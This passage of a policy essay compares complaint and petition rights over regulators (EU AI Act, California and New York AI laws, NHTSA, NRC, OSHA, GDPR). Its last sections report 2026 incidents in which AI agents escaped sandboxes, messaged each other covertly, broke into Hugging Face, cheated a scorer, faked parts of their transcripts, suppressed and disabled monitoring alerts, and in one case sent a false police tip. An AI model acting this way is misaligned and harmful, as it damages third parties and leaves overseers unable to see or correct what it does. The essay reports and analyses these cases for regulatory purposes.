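Her university might itself qualify. A provider under the Act can offer its system free of charge, so a university that runs its own free study assistant on the developer's model may well be a downstream provider. Article 89(2) doesn't require the infringement to have harmed the complainant. However, officials could regard releasing a tool solely to gain the right to complain as an abuse of the channel.

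The Belgian national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider, but only where that is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own tasks. But if its suspicion concerns an AI system that the AI Office supervises, such as the developer's chatbot, the office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will act or explaining why it won't. If the office acts, it must also report major developments and the outcome to the national contact point.

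No private complainant gets comparable treatment. A person with a good case about an AI system may therefore do better to convince a national official than to fill in the AI Office's form, if the official has the time and technical knowledge to write a reasoned request.

### What a named informant gives up

Anyone who sends the Commission evidence against a model provider should expect the company's lawyers to read it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to see their own file, and a company facing a fine needs to know the evidence against it to respond.

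The Commission opens the file only after it has sent the company its preliminary findings. If the case ends earlier, the company has no right under these rules to see the file. Once the findings are out, access has two levels:

- The company itself receives every document that the findings mention, after the Commission has blacked out business secrets and other confidential information.
- Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company engages may see the whole file without redactions. They must not show it to the company or use it for anything other than the case and related proceedings.

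Under Article 9 of the European Commission's procedural regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents agrees that it may let the developer's lawyers read them. This applies to a researcher who emails her test logs to the AI Office, even if she didn't know the rule.

A person who gives the Commission documents can limit what the company under review sees. The Commission may ask her to mark confidential passages and supply a version without them. If she ignores the request, it may treat everything as open to the company. If the Commission disagrees that a passage is confidential, she has one week to object, and it must then wait at least another week before disclosing anything. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document even from the company's outside lawyers, if the likely harm to the person who supplied it outweighs the company's need to see it.

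These protections cover confidential information better than professional relationships. The company's outside experts may come from the same small field as the researcher and could later review her grant applications. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation, but they will still remember what they learned about her.

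A downstream provider has more to lose, because it depends on the company it accuses. PPC Land describes the choice to file as a commercial decision as much as a legal one. The complainant has to give its name, and the Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing the case. The procedural regulation doesn't stop a developer from raising a complainant's prices or ending its contract, though contract or competition law might protect the complainant. A small company could reasonably decide to switch to another model instead of complaining.

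A researcher may be slightly safer going through the panel or a national authority, because the accused company has no right to see those bodies' internal documents or correspondence. But the Commission can still use anything it needs to prove an infringement, and it would probably want the researcher's original logs.

### Should more people be able to complain?

One sensible reason to keep the right to complain about model providers narrow is the AI Office's limited capacity. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. If thousands of people could demand a reply about a well-known model, officials might spend their time replying instead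 of testing the model.

How much complaints strain a regulator's capacity depends on what complainants are entitled to. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 people complain in a year. If reading and sorting each complaint takes half a day, the work takes 1,000 days, or between four and five full-time staff at 220 days each. If every complaint needs a reasoned decision that takes five days, the total is 10,000 days, or about 45 staff. Limited capacity is therefore a strong argument against a right to a decision, but a much weaker one against a right to file. Article 85 already separates the two, since it lets everyone complain about AI systems but obliges the authority only to take the complaint into account.

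A second worry is that competitors would use complaints to tie up a rival in paperwork. The current rules don't prevent this. Many downstream providers compete with the model developer's own products, and the Act's definition of a downstream provider includes companies that build on their own models. Read literally, this would let one frontier developer file against another. The Commission describes the channel more narrowly, referring to systems that contain another provider's model, but a large technology company could meet that condition with a single minor product, while the researcher in Ghent, who sells nothing, could not.

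The third argument is that the duties in Article 55 are technical, so judging compliance takes expertise. A panel of specialists can tell whether a developer assessed a chatbot's risks properly, but a member of the public who has had one alarming conversation with it rarely can. Downstream providers can also judge whether they received the documentation they were owed.

Companies that build apps on an AI model are much less likely to notice that it can help someone attack a water plant or make a poison, because customers of a medicines app, for example, don't ask for that. The people who look for such dangers are mostly academics, independent testers and safety organisations. The Commission filled most of the scientific panel from universities, so it evidently trusts academics to judge these questions. Yet an academic outside the panel has no right to put a case to the AI Office, and a panel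 member needs 30 colleagues to agree before the office must respond.

A limited change would meet most of these objections. The EU could let anyone complain about a breach of the model rules. Complaints would have to be "duly reasoned" and identify the facts and the provision concerned, as those from downstream providers already must. This would screen complaints by their quality instead of by who sent them. The office would have to acknowledge each complaint, group those about the same model, and report once a year on what it had done about them. It could still choose which cases to investigate.

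Some risk of abuse would remain, particularly if people used AI to write plausible complaints in bulk. Requiring complainants to give their names would deter some abusers, but also honest researchers who know that the developer's lawyers may read what they send. The Commission would therefore need to offer to keep an informant's identity from the company unless the case could not proceed without it.

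## When a regulator must answer an outsider: petitions, inspections and courts

A right to complain does little for an outsider if officials can ignore the complaint. Some older laws oblige them to respond, and a few oblige them to investigate. The five laws below are listed roughly from the weakest duty to the strongest.

| Law | Who may file | What officials must do | Deadline | Can a court review a refusal? |
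|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear petitions | Anyone | Act, or refuse in writing with reasons | "A reasonable time" | Generally not |
| US car defect petitions | Any interested person | Grant or refuse, and publish the reasons for refusing | 120 days | Generally not |
| UK super-complaints | Consumer bodies that the government has designated | Publish a response with reasons | 90 days | Yes, under general administrative law |
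| US workplace complaints | Employees and their representatives | Inspect if there are reasonable grounds | As soon as practicable | Only in some cases of imminent danger |
| EU data protection complaints | The person whose data is at issue | Investigate as far as appropriate and report the outcome | Three months for news of progress | Yes, in full |

### Nuclear plants: a written answer

Section 2.206 of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Requests for action under this subpart*) lets anyone ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The petitioner must specify the action she wants and the facts behind it. Within "a reasonable time", the responsible director must either start a proceeding or write to her with the reasons for refusing. She cannot appeal to the commissioners who head the agency, although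 they have 25 days to review the refusal on their own initiative.

Under the NRC's *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019), a letter that raises a safety concern without requesting enforcement goes through a different process. A petitioner therefore has to request a specific action to get a formal decision.

Petitioning a regulator rarely gets an outsider the action she asks for. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2017 that the agency had issued no orders in response to any of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Some of those petitions may still have had an effect, because the NRC can deal with a concern in other ways. Seven of the agency's own electrical engineers petitioned as private citizens, according to the campaign group Fairewinds' *2.206 "Put Up or Shut Down" Petition*, and asked the NRC to enforce its existing rules for nuclear plants or shut the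 plants down.

### Car defects: a deadline and published reasons

Congress gave car owners a stronger right in 1974. Section 30162 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets "any interested person" petition NHTSA, the car safety regulator, to decide whether a vehicle has a safety defect. NHTSA must grant or deny the petition within 120 days of its filing. If it grants the petition, it must promptly begin a proceeding to decide the question. If it refuses, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

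A petition takes more work than a complaint. According to an Associated Press investigation carried by Claims Journal (2014), a complaint describes a single incident, while a petition offers evidence of a problem in many vehicles. Complaints are far more common. Drivers filed only 15 petitions between 2010 and August 2014. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 76,304 owner complaints and 38 new investigations between April 2025 and March 2026. Manufacturers started many of that year's 1,008 recalls without an investigation.

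Most petitions fail, according to the law firm Sidley's *Open for Business*. NHTSA has refused at least five since August 2025, including petitions about plastic shields coming loose under Ford Explorers (*Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP25-001*) and wheel fasteners on heavy trucks. It does grant some. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), by the transport department's inspector general, describes one that NHTSA received in October 2018 and granted 331 days later.

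NHTSA missed the deadline for 12 of the 15 drivers' petitions that the Associated Press examined. In the inspector general's sample from 2018 and 2019, petitions stayed open for 339 days on average, and the agency took 695 days to refuse one of them. Staff blamed the large volume of correspondence and slow replies from manufacturers, and said managers needed time to word refusals tactfully. In June 2026, NHTSA refused a petition that two people had filed in October 2021 about runaway throttles in Kia and Hyundai cars, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Declines Probe Into Runaway Throttle Claims* (2026).

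NHTSA pays no fine when it misses its deadline for answering a petition, though it has fined carmakers millions of dollars for missing their own deadlines. Joan Claybrook, who used to run the agency, has suggested giving it more time for complex petitions and cutting its funding, or the administrator's salary, if it is still late.

The 120-day limit on answering a petition no longer applies once NHTSA agrees to investigate, and in one case most of the delay came after that point. In November 2009, Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned for an investigation into fires in Jeeps with fuel tanks behind the rear axle. NHTSA took more than nine months to grant the petition, then nearly three years to reach a recall. Ditlow counted at least 31 deaths in rear crashes involving fire after he filed. Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, maintained that the vehicles were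 as safe as comparable ones.

#### One petition from filing to refusal

Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, says he was trapped in his car in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Faces NHTSA Probe Over Model 3 Emergency Door Handles* (2025). In a letter dated 7 November 2025, he asked NHTSA to investigate the 2022 Model 3. He argued that the mechanical door release, which occupants need if the car loses power, was hard to find and therefore broke a federal safety standard.

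According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency received the petition on 24 November and opened a file on 23 December. The 120-day deadline passed on 24 March 2026, and the agency refused the petition on 22 July, after 240 days. It had searched its databases and found one matching complaint among about 179,000 cars, which concerned Clouse's own car. It also found that the standard he cited sets requirements for locks and hinges but not for the labelling or position of an emergency release.

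Another petitioner had asked NHTSA to write a new standard requiring obvious emergency exits in all vehicles, and the agency agreed to start work on one. According to Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules*, such rules take years and usually cover only future cars, so a new standard is unlikely to change Clouse's door.

Clouse lost, but the reasons were published, so other owners can see that their complaints could change the result, and Congress can see that the standard has a gap. A person who reports an AI incident to Cal OES gets no such explanation.

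### Super-complaints: fewer people, a faster answer

Britain gives certain organisations, but not individuals, a right to an answer. Under section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002, a designated consumer body, such as Citizens Advice or Which?, can make a "super-complaint" to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about features of a market that appear to be "significantly harming the interests of consumers". Within 90 days, the CMA must publish a response stating whether it will act, what it proposes to do and why.

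Ministers decide who can make super-complaints. When Consumer Scotland applied in 2025, the government consulted the public and cited the body's accounts as evidence of its independence and integrity, according to Business Companion's *Consultation on Consumer Scotland's super-complaint application* (2025). The *Financial Services Act 2012* created a similar right to complain to the financial regulator.

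The CMA has met the deadline in a complicated case. On 28 September 2018, Citizens Advice complained that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones, and the CMA published its response 82 days later. *How Super-Complaints Have Shaped UK Legislation and Regulation* (Rankin, 2024) describes other super-complaints about card surcharges and payment protection insurance that banks had mis-sold. Designated bodies have staff who can gather evidence from thousands of customers before filing, which makes it easier for the regulator to answer quickly. But a person with one alarming experience must first persuade one of these bodies to take it up.

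### Workplaces: an inspection

American employees or their representative can trigger an inspection by writing to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, about an imminent danger or a violation that threatens physical harm. Under section 8(f) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, they must sign the notice and give the grounds "with reasonable particularity". If OSHA finds reasonable grounds to believe that the violation or danger exists, it "shall make a special inspection" as soon as practicable. If it finds none, it must tell the employees in writing.

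The employer gets a copy of the notice no later than the start of the inspection, but officials must leave out the employees' names if the employees ask. A safety researcher at an AI company would value this because she could stay anonymous to her employer while the inspectors knew who she was and could ask her follow-up questions.

Officials still decide what counts as reasonable grounds, and an inspection need not lead to a fine. According to Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement*, the agency controls the process throughout and the Act gives employees almost no remedy of their own. One narrow exception lets an employee ask a court to intervene if the Labor Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order against an imminent danger.

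### Why American courts rarely make a regulator act

In the early 1980s, prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection asked the FDA to intervene, arguing that it had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The FDA refused, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend its staff and money, and knows its priorities better than judges do. It added that a refusal does not coerce anyone and resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge a suspect.

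The presumption does not hold if Congress has written a standard that a court can apply. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski*, decided ten years before *Heckler*, a union member had complained about an election, and the statute said that the Labor Secretary "shall" sue on finding probable cause of a violation. The Supreme Court allowed a limited review of the Secretary's reasons for not suing. In *Heckler*, the Court explained that the drug law contained no comparable instruction.

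A duty to publish reasons does not make a refusal reviewable in court. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled that NHTSA's refusals of defect petitions fall under *Heckler*, so Clouse probably could not have overturned the refusal of his petition. He might have had more success in April 2026, when NHTSA's answer was overdue. Federal courts can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, such as making a decision by a deadline, but they can't tell it which decision to make.

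A federal plaintiff must also have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. A person who is only worried that an AI company is breaking the law does not meet this test. A right to sue granted by Congress is not enough by itself, as the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). Standing is especially hard to establish for plaintiffs who want the government to pursue someone else. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states had no standing to challenge federal officials for arresting too few immigrants.

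Congress can still let outsiders challenge a regulator's refusal to act. For example, if the Federal Election Commission dismisses a person's complaint, election law allows that person to challenge the dismissal in court. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted an organisation to disclose its donors and spending, and the Supreme Court accepted that being denied this information was an injury.

### Data protection in the EU: a complainant can sue the authority

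Under Article 77 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who believes an organisation has misused their personal data may complain to a data protection authority. The authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant the outcome. Under Article 78, the complainant can go to court if the authority rejects the complaint or if they have heard nothing after three months.

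Three rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, define what this right is worth.

The first, C-26/22 (December 2023), concerned two Germans who had been released from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register deleted this information after six months, but SCHUFA, a credit rating company, kept it for three years. The authority in the state of Hesse rejected their complaints and argued that a complaint was only a kind of petition, so a court could check little more than whether the authority had dealt with it. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the complaints procedure exists to protect people's rights and that national courts must be able to review the authority's decision in full, including its substance.

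A complainant who wins in court is not entitled to have the organisation punished. In C-768/21 (September 2024), an employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The customer wanted the authority to fine the bank. The Court held that an authority that finds a breach need not impose a fine or use its other corrective powers if doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate, for example because the organisation has already fixed the problem.

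C-416/23 (January 2025) concerned an Austrian who had sent his national authority 77 similar complaints in about 20 months. The authority refused the latest as "excessive". The Court ruled that the number of complaints alone does not make them excessive. The authority must show that the person intends to abuse the system, and may then charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act.

The GDPR protects people's rights over their own data, so it is natural that it also lets them sue an authority that does nothing about their complaint. Someone in Lyon could use this right if a chatbot company mishandled her medical records, but not if the chatbot gave her dangerous advice. The EU AI Act's complaint routes create no similar right.

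### Who can enforce the state AI laws

Only the state Attorney General can sue for the main penalties under California's and New York's frontier AI laws. The National Law Review reads California's SB 53 as allowing no private suit for noncompliance, and New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, provides that it should not be read as creating a private right to sue.

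In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 when it released a new coding model (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI disputed the allegation. The group could publish its argument and send it to the Attorney General, but it could not ask a judge to decide the question or make the Attorney General explain a decision not to act.

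SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so private suits under other laws are still possible. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks another law. A company that spent money repairing servers after an AI agent broke in might argue that the developer violated SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. The developer would reply that only the Attorney General may enforce the Act. The company could answer that this restriction covers only the civil penalty, and that it was asking for an injunction and its money back instead. No court appears to have settled the point.

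The Attorney General can use the older laws too. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so one defendant would need to commit 400 violations to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. The state is also seeking any profits from OpenAI's conduct and court orders against that conduct, which could matter far more than the penalties. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No law required him to bring the case, and no outsider could have forced him to.

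#### What an ignored reporter can do

Suppose the daughter of the man who took ibuprofen with his warfarin has written to Cal OES and heard nothing for six months. *Heckler* and the federal injury rule don't bind state courts, which have their own tests. California's courts can order an official to perform a duty that leaves no room for choice, and New York has a similar procedure. But both states' laws provide only that officials "may" review reports from the public, so a judge would have nothing to order. A Californian would have a better argument if Cal OES failed to produce its annual summary or to review the reports that developers file, because the Act requires both.

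An outsider can complain to the Attorney General, but neither the Attorney General nor Cal OES has to answer. The outsider can also publish their account or take it to a legislator, who can question Cal OES in public.

Her father can sue the developer for his injury, which is a stronger option. The state AI laws don't prevent this, and New York's even preserves a developer's right to argue in such a case that someone else was responsible. He would have to prove that the chatbot's answer was defective or careless and that it caused the bleeding, and would probably need a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

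### How a petition right for AI incidents could work

A state could keep its incident portal for people who only want to describe an event, and add a petition for people who want the authorities to act. The petition should go to the attorney general, who can sue, while developers keep reporting to Cal OES. The rules could combine parts of the older laws:

1. Anyone may petition. She must name the company, describe the facts, attach evidence that officials can check, and specify the action she wants.
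2. The office acknowledges the petition within 10 working days and tells her if it belongs with another agency.
3. If there are reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the AI law, the office must ask the company for the relevant records.
4. The office grants or refuses the petition within 120 days. It may extend the deadline once, with an explanation.
5. It publishes its reasons, without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.
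6. If it misses the deadline, the petitioner can ask a court to order a decision. The court cannot order the office to sue.

The duty to ask for records, which comes from the workplace law, matters most because outsiders usually lack the evidence to prove their case. Suppose the watchdog group had filed such a petition on 1 March 2027. It could attach the developer's published safety framework and the safety report on the new model, and point to a promised safeguard that the report does not mention. If officials found that reasonable, they would have to ask for the company's internal assessment. The group would have a decision by 29 June, unless the office extended the deadline.

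The daughter would lose, because her father's injury is not a critical safety incident, but she would get a letter explaining why and the name of an agency that might help. If many people received the same refusal, the published reasons would show legislators that their definition excludes a common kind of harm.

As Clouse's case illustrates, it helps if people can also petition for new rules. In New York, DIGIT could act on such a petition because it can write rules. In California, the Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not of a critical safety incident. The state would have to add that definition to the list before a petition there could have much effect.

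#### Cost

Petitions about cars and nuclear plants are few, at roughly three to ten a year. If each took 15 working days, ten would take 150 days, less than one person's working year. But AI tools make petitions much easier to write, and a thousand at 15 days each would occupy about 68 people. If officials spent half a day checking each one for evidence and rejected 950, reviewing the other 50 at 15 days each would bring the total to 1,250 days, or just under six people's work for a year. The review times, the thousand petitions and the number rejected are invented, but they illustrate that the workload depends mostly on how quickly officials can reject a petition that lacks evidence.

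Fees on developers could pay for answering petitions. New York funds its AI office this way, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which describes the version of the bill signed in December 2025. Fees would protect the budget if the legislature lost interest, but they would also give companies a reason to lobby for fewer petitions.

#### Competitors

A competitor could use a petition to burden a company with document requests or to put an accusation on the public record. But it might also be the only outsider with enough expertise to notice a real violation, so banning petitions from competitors would exclude some of the best ones. Officials could instead publish nothing until they reach a decision, never show petitioners the records they obtain, and require petitioners to declare any financial interest. For repeated abuse, a sensible test is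 the one in the Austrian ruling, under which the office could charge a fee or refuse to act only if it showed that the petitioner intended to abuse the system.

Britain's solution, a list of designated bodies, would exclude competitors. It would suit consumer harms that many people suffer, such as bad medical advice from chatbots. It would work less well for a single dangerous event that one engineer saw, because she would have to give her evidence to an organisation that may have neither the technical staff to judge it nor a secure way to store it.

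#### Secrecy

The public benefits from a petition mainly through the published reasons, which are also what companies would resist most. A refusal could reveal that a company's monitoring has a particular weakness, or that officials have examined an unreleased model. The office could publish a short version and keep the details in a confidential annex that a judge could read. If it could decide alone what to remove, it might publish refusals that explain nothing. Each published refusal should therefore state at least the rule at issue, whether officials obtained the company's records, and whether they refused because of the law, the evidence or a lack of staff.

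The petitioner needs some secrecy as well. Officials could withhold her name from the company on request, as workplace inspectors do.

#### Priorities

The most serious objection is the one the Supreme Court accepted in *Heckler*. Officials with a fixed staff would have to answer petitions on time and postpone work that has no deadline, such as investigating a risk no outsider has noticed. Petitioners tend to write about what they can see, which for AI means rude or wrong chatbot answers more often than stolen model weights or a model that deceives its developer.

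Officials who set their own priorities also miss things. In the 2000s, NHTSA received thousands of complaints about General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches, which investigators have linked to at least 13 deaths, but it failed to see the pattern. Nobody filed a petition. NHTSA might have denied one, but it would then have had to publish its reasons for not investigating, and the people collecting evidence of the defect could have responded.

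A legislature could limit the damage by letting the office refuse a petition when its staff have more urgent work, as long as it gives that reason. It could also let officials answer similar petitions together. Officials would then not have to open an investigation they consider a waste of time, but they would have to defend that judgement in public.

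## How the incidents of 2026 reached regulators

Between May and October 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside computer systems, or used live websites, without being told to. These were the first real test of the new reporting laws. The table draws partly on Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and on CNN and The Indian Express for the Meta and Google cases.

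| Case | Who noticed | Who told whom, and when | Duty to report | Review that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. It also notified EU authorities. | None in California, according to Cal OES; probably one under the EU's Code of Practice | State subpoenas, a California lawsuit, questions from the AI Office and a limited outside investigation |
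| Claude models that entered outside systems | Unclear | Anthropic told the public about four cases between 30 July and 9 September | None in California | Anthropic's own assessment and questions from the AI Office |
| The case reported by UK government testers | The testers | The testers reported it; the date is unclear | None for testers | Unclear; Anthropic's assessment of its four cases does not include it |
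| Meta and Google models that entered companies' systems | Unclear | Meta's case became public in August and Google's in September | None in California for Meta's case; Google's probably fell outside the definition too | None known |
| Claude's visa applications | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic told the US government, and the public in October | None | The White House task force demanded immediate disclosure in future |

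The State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications Claude filed in May and August, and said nobody had compromised its systems. News of another Anthropic case took longer to reach the people affected. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have helped much, because most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip.

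### What OpenAI knew, and when

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and had since been stopped. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, OpenAI first responded as a customer, contacting Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly the next day and has updated its statement several times since.

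By then the FBI already knew about the attack, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The FBI enforces none of the AI reporting laws.

OpenAI's technical report also shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
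- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

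OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, reporting that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

If a law had required developers to report a loss of control even when nobody was hurt, and the deadline had run from the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour limit like New York's would have made the report due on 30 June, eight days before the agents behind the attack reached the internet. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. An earlier report could have prevented the attack only if an official had read it quickly and persuaded OpenAI to keep the tests switched off.

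### Testing Cal OES's finding

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing of the California Assembly that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow was clearly right about three of the four types of critical safety incident. Tampering with model weights and loss of control count only if there is a death or injury, and nobody was hurt, although "loss of control" describes the event well. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

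The third type is harm from a catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the acts the law lists. According to OpenAI, agents copied four private code repositories and controlled a number of servers for a time. That is a serious breach for Hugging Face, but nothing suggests harm anywhere near the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

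The remaining type, deception of the developer, requires no injury and is much harder to dismiss. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

Outside researchers also found evidence of deception, with agents faking part of the record of what they were doing in about 7% of the transcripts examined. But the experiments were small, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The researchers found few signs that agents were trying to deceive people. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a model cannot get round a check that does not exist. A lawyer for the state could reply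 that the agents were tampering with records OpenAI relied on to see what its models were doing.

The deception must also show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI's technical report helps the state on this point because it describes the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape".

Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible but not certain, as LawAI's researchers also found. He stated it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports, which contain most of the public evidence on deception. Cal OES may have had confidential information, but the reason its spokesperson gave, that the law does not cover every cybersecurity incident, does not address deception.

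A later discovery fits the deception type better. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the state's complaint, which says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. Any report OpenAI filed about this is confidential.

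### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI. It was probably not obliged to under the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. The company could argue that the damage did not amount to serious harm to property. Its case for not having to report would be weaker if the agents had read personal data, since that might breach EU law that protects fundamental rights. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the attack had exposed customers' or partners' data.

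The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is stricter because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its report was due by 25 July under the Code's five-day deadline. It is unclear whether the company reported by then.

An unreleased research model did about 95% of the agents' work, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act's rules cover models that are not on the market. OpenAI could not easily have relied on the argument that they don't, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it does sell, did most of the rest. So it probably had to notify the AI Office, because of the Code and not the Act's definition. It risked little by being late, since the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August.

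OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a separate event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the report on 7 September, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). Regnier said that officials were examining it, but did not say when it had arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under.

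Hennis, who writes for a firm that sells training on the AI Act, doubts that the wiki case met the legal definition. He suggests that a company might file anyway because, under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and because OpenAI had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more.

Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before they disclosed it publicly. The wiki activity dates from the spring, so it may be the May incident that the Commission says OpenAI failed to report, according to Soares. If so, the company filed late and only then appeared to go further than the law required.

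### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

No law required an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI invited one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit but invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

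The agreement set these limits:

- The investigators could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and answer seven agreed questions. Almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, which is why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the period as a single week.
- They left out the agents' behaviour during training in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.
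- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failures, the company's own investigation or its plans for repairs.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. The investigators state that, apart from passages they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Within these limits, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models wanted solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without being caught. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that motive.

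The investigators had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It sometimes described the attacking agents' behaviour too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

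Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence would not have this concern, because its access would not depend on an invitation.

Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI's terms, which let it redact the text and refuse future access, gave the company too much control for the report to be called independent. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and that a limited report was much better than only the company's own. Both points are fair. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but provides little evidence of what OpenAI's managers did.

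Employees who tried to help the investigators may have taken a risk. OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, and one of them confirmed having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company rules. SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't cover disclosures to an outside evaluator, even one the company invited.

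### California's path to a lawsuit

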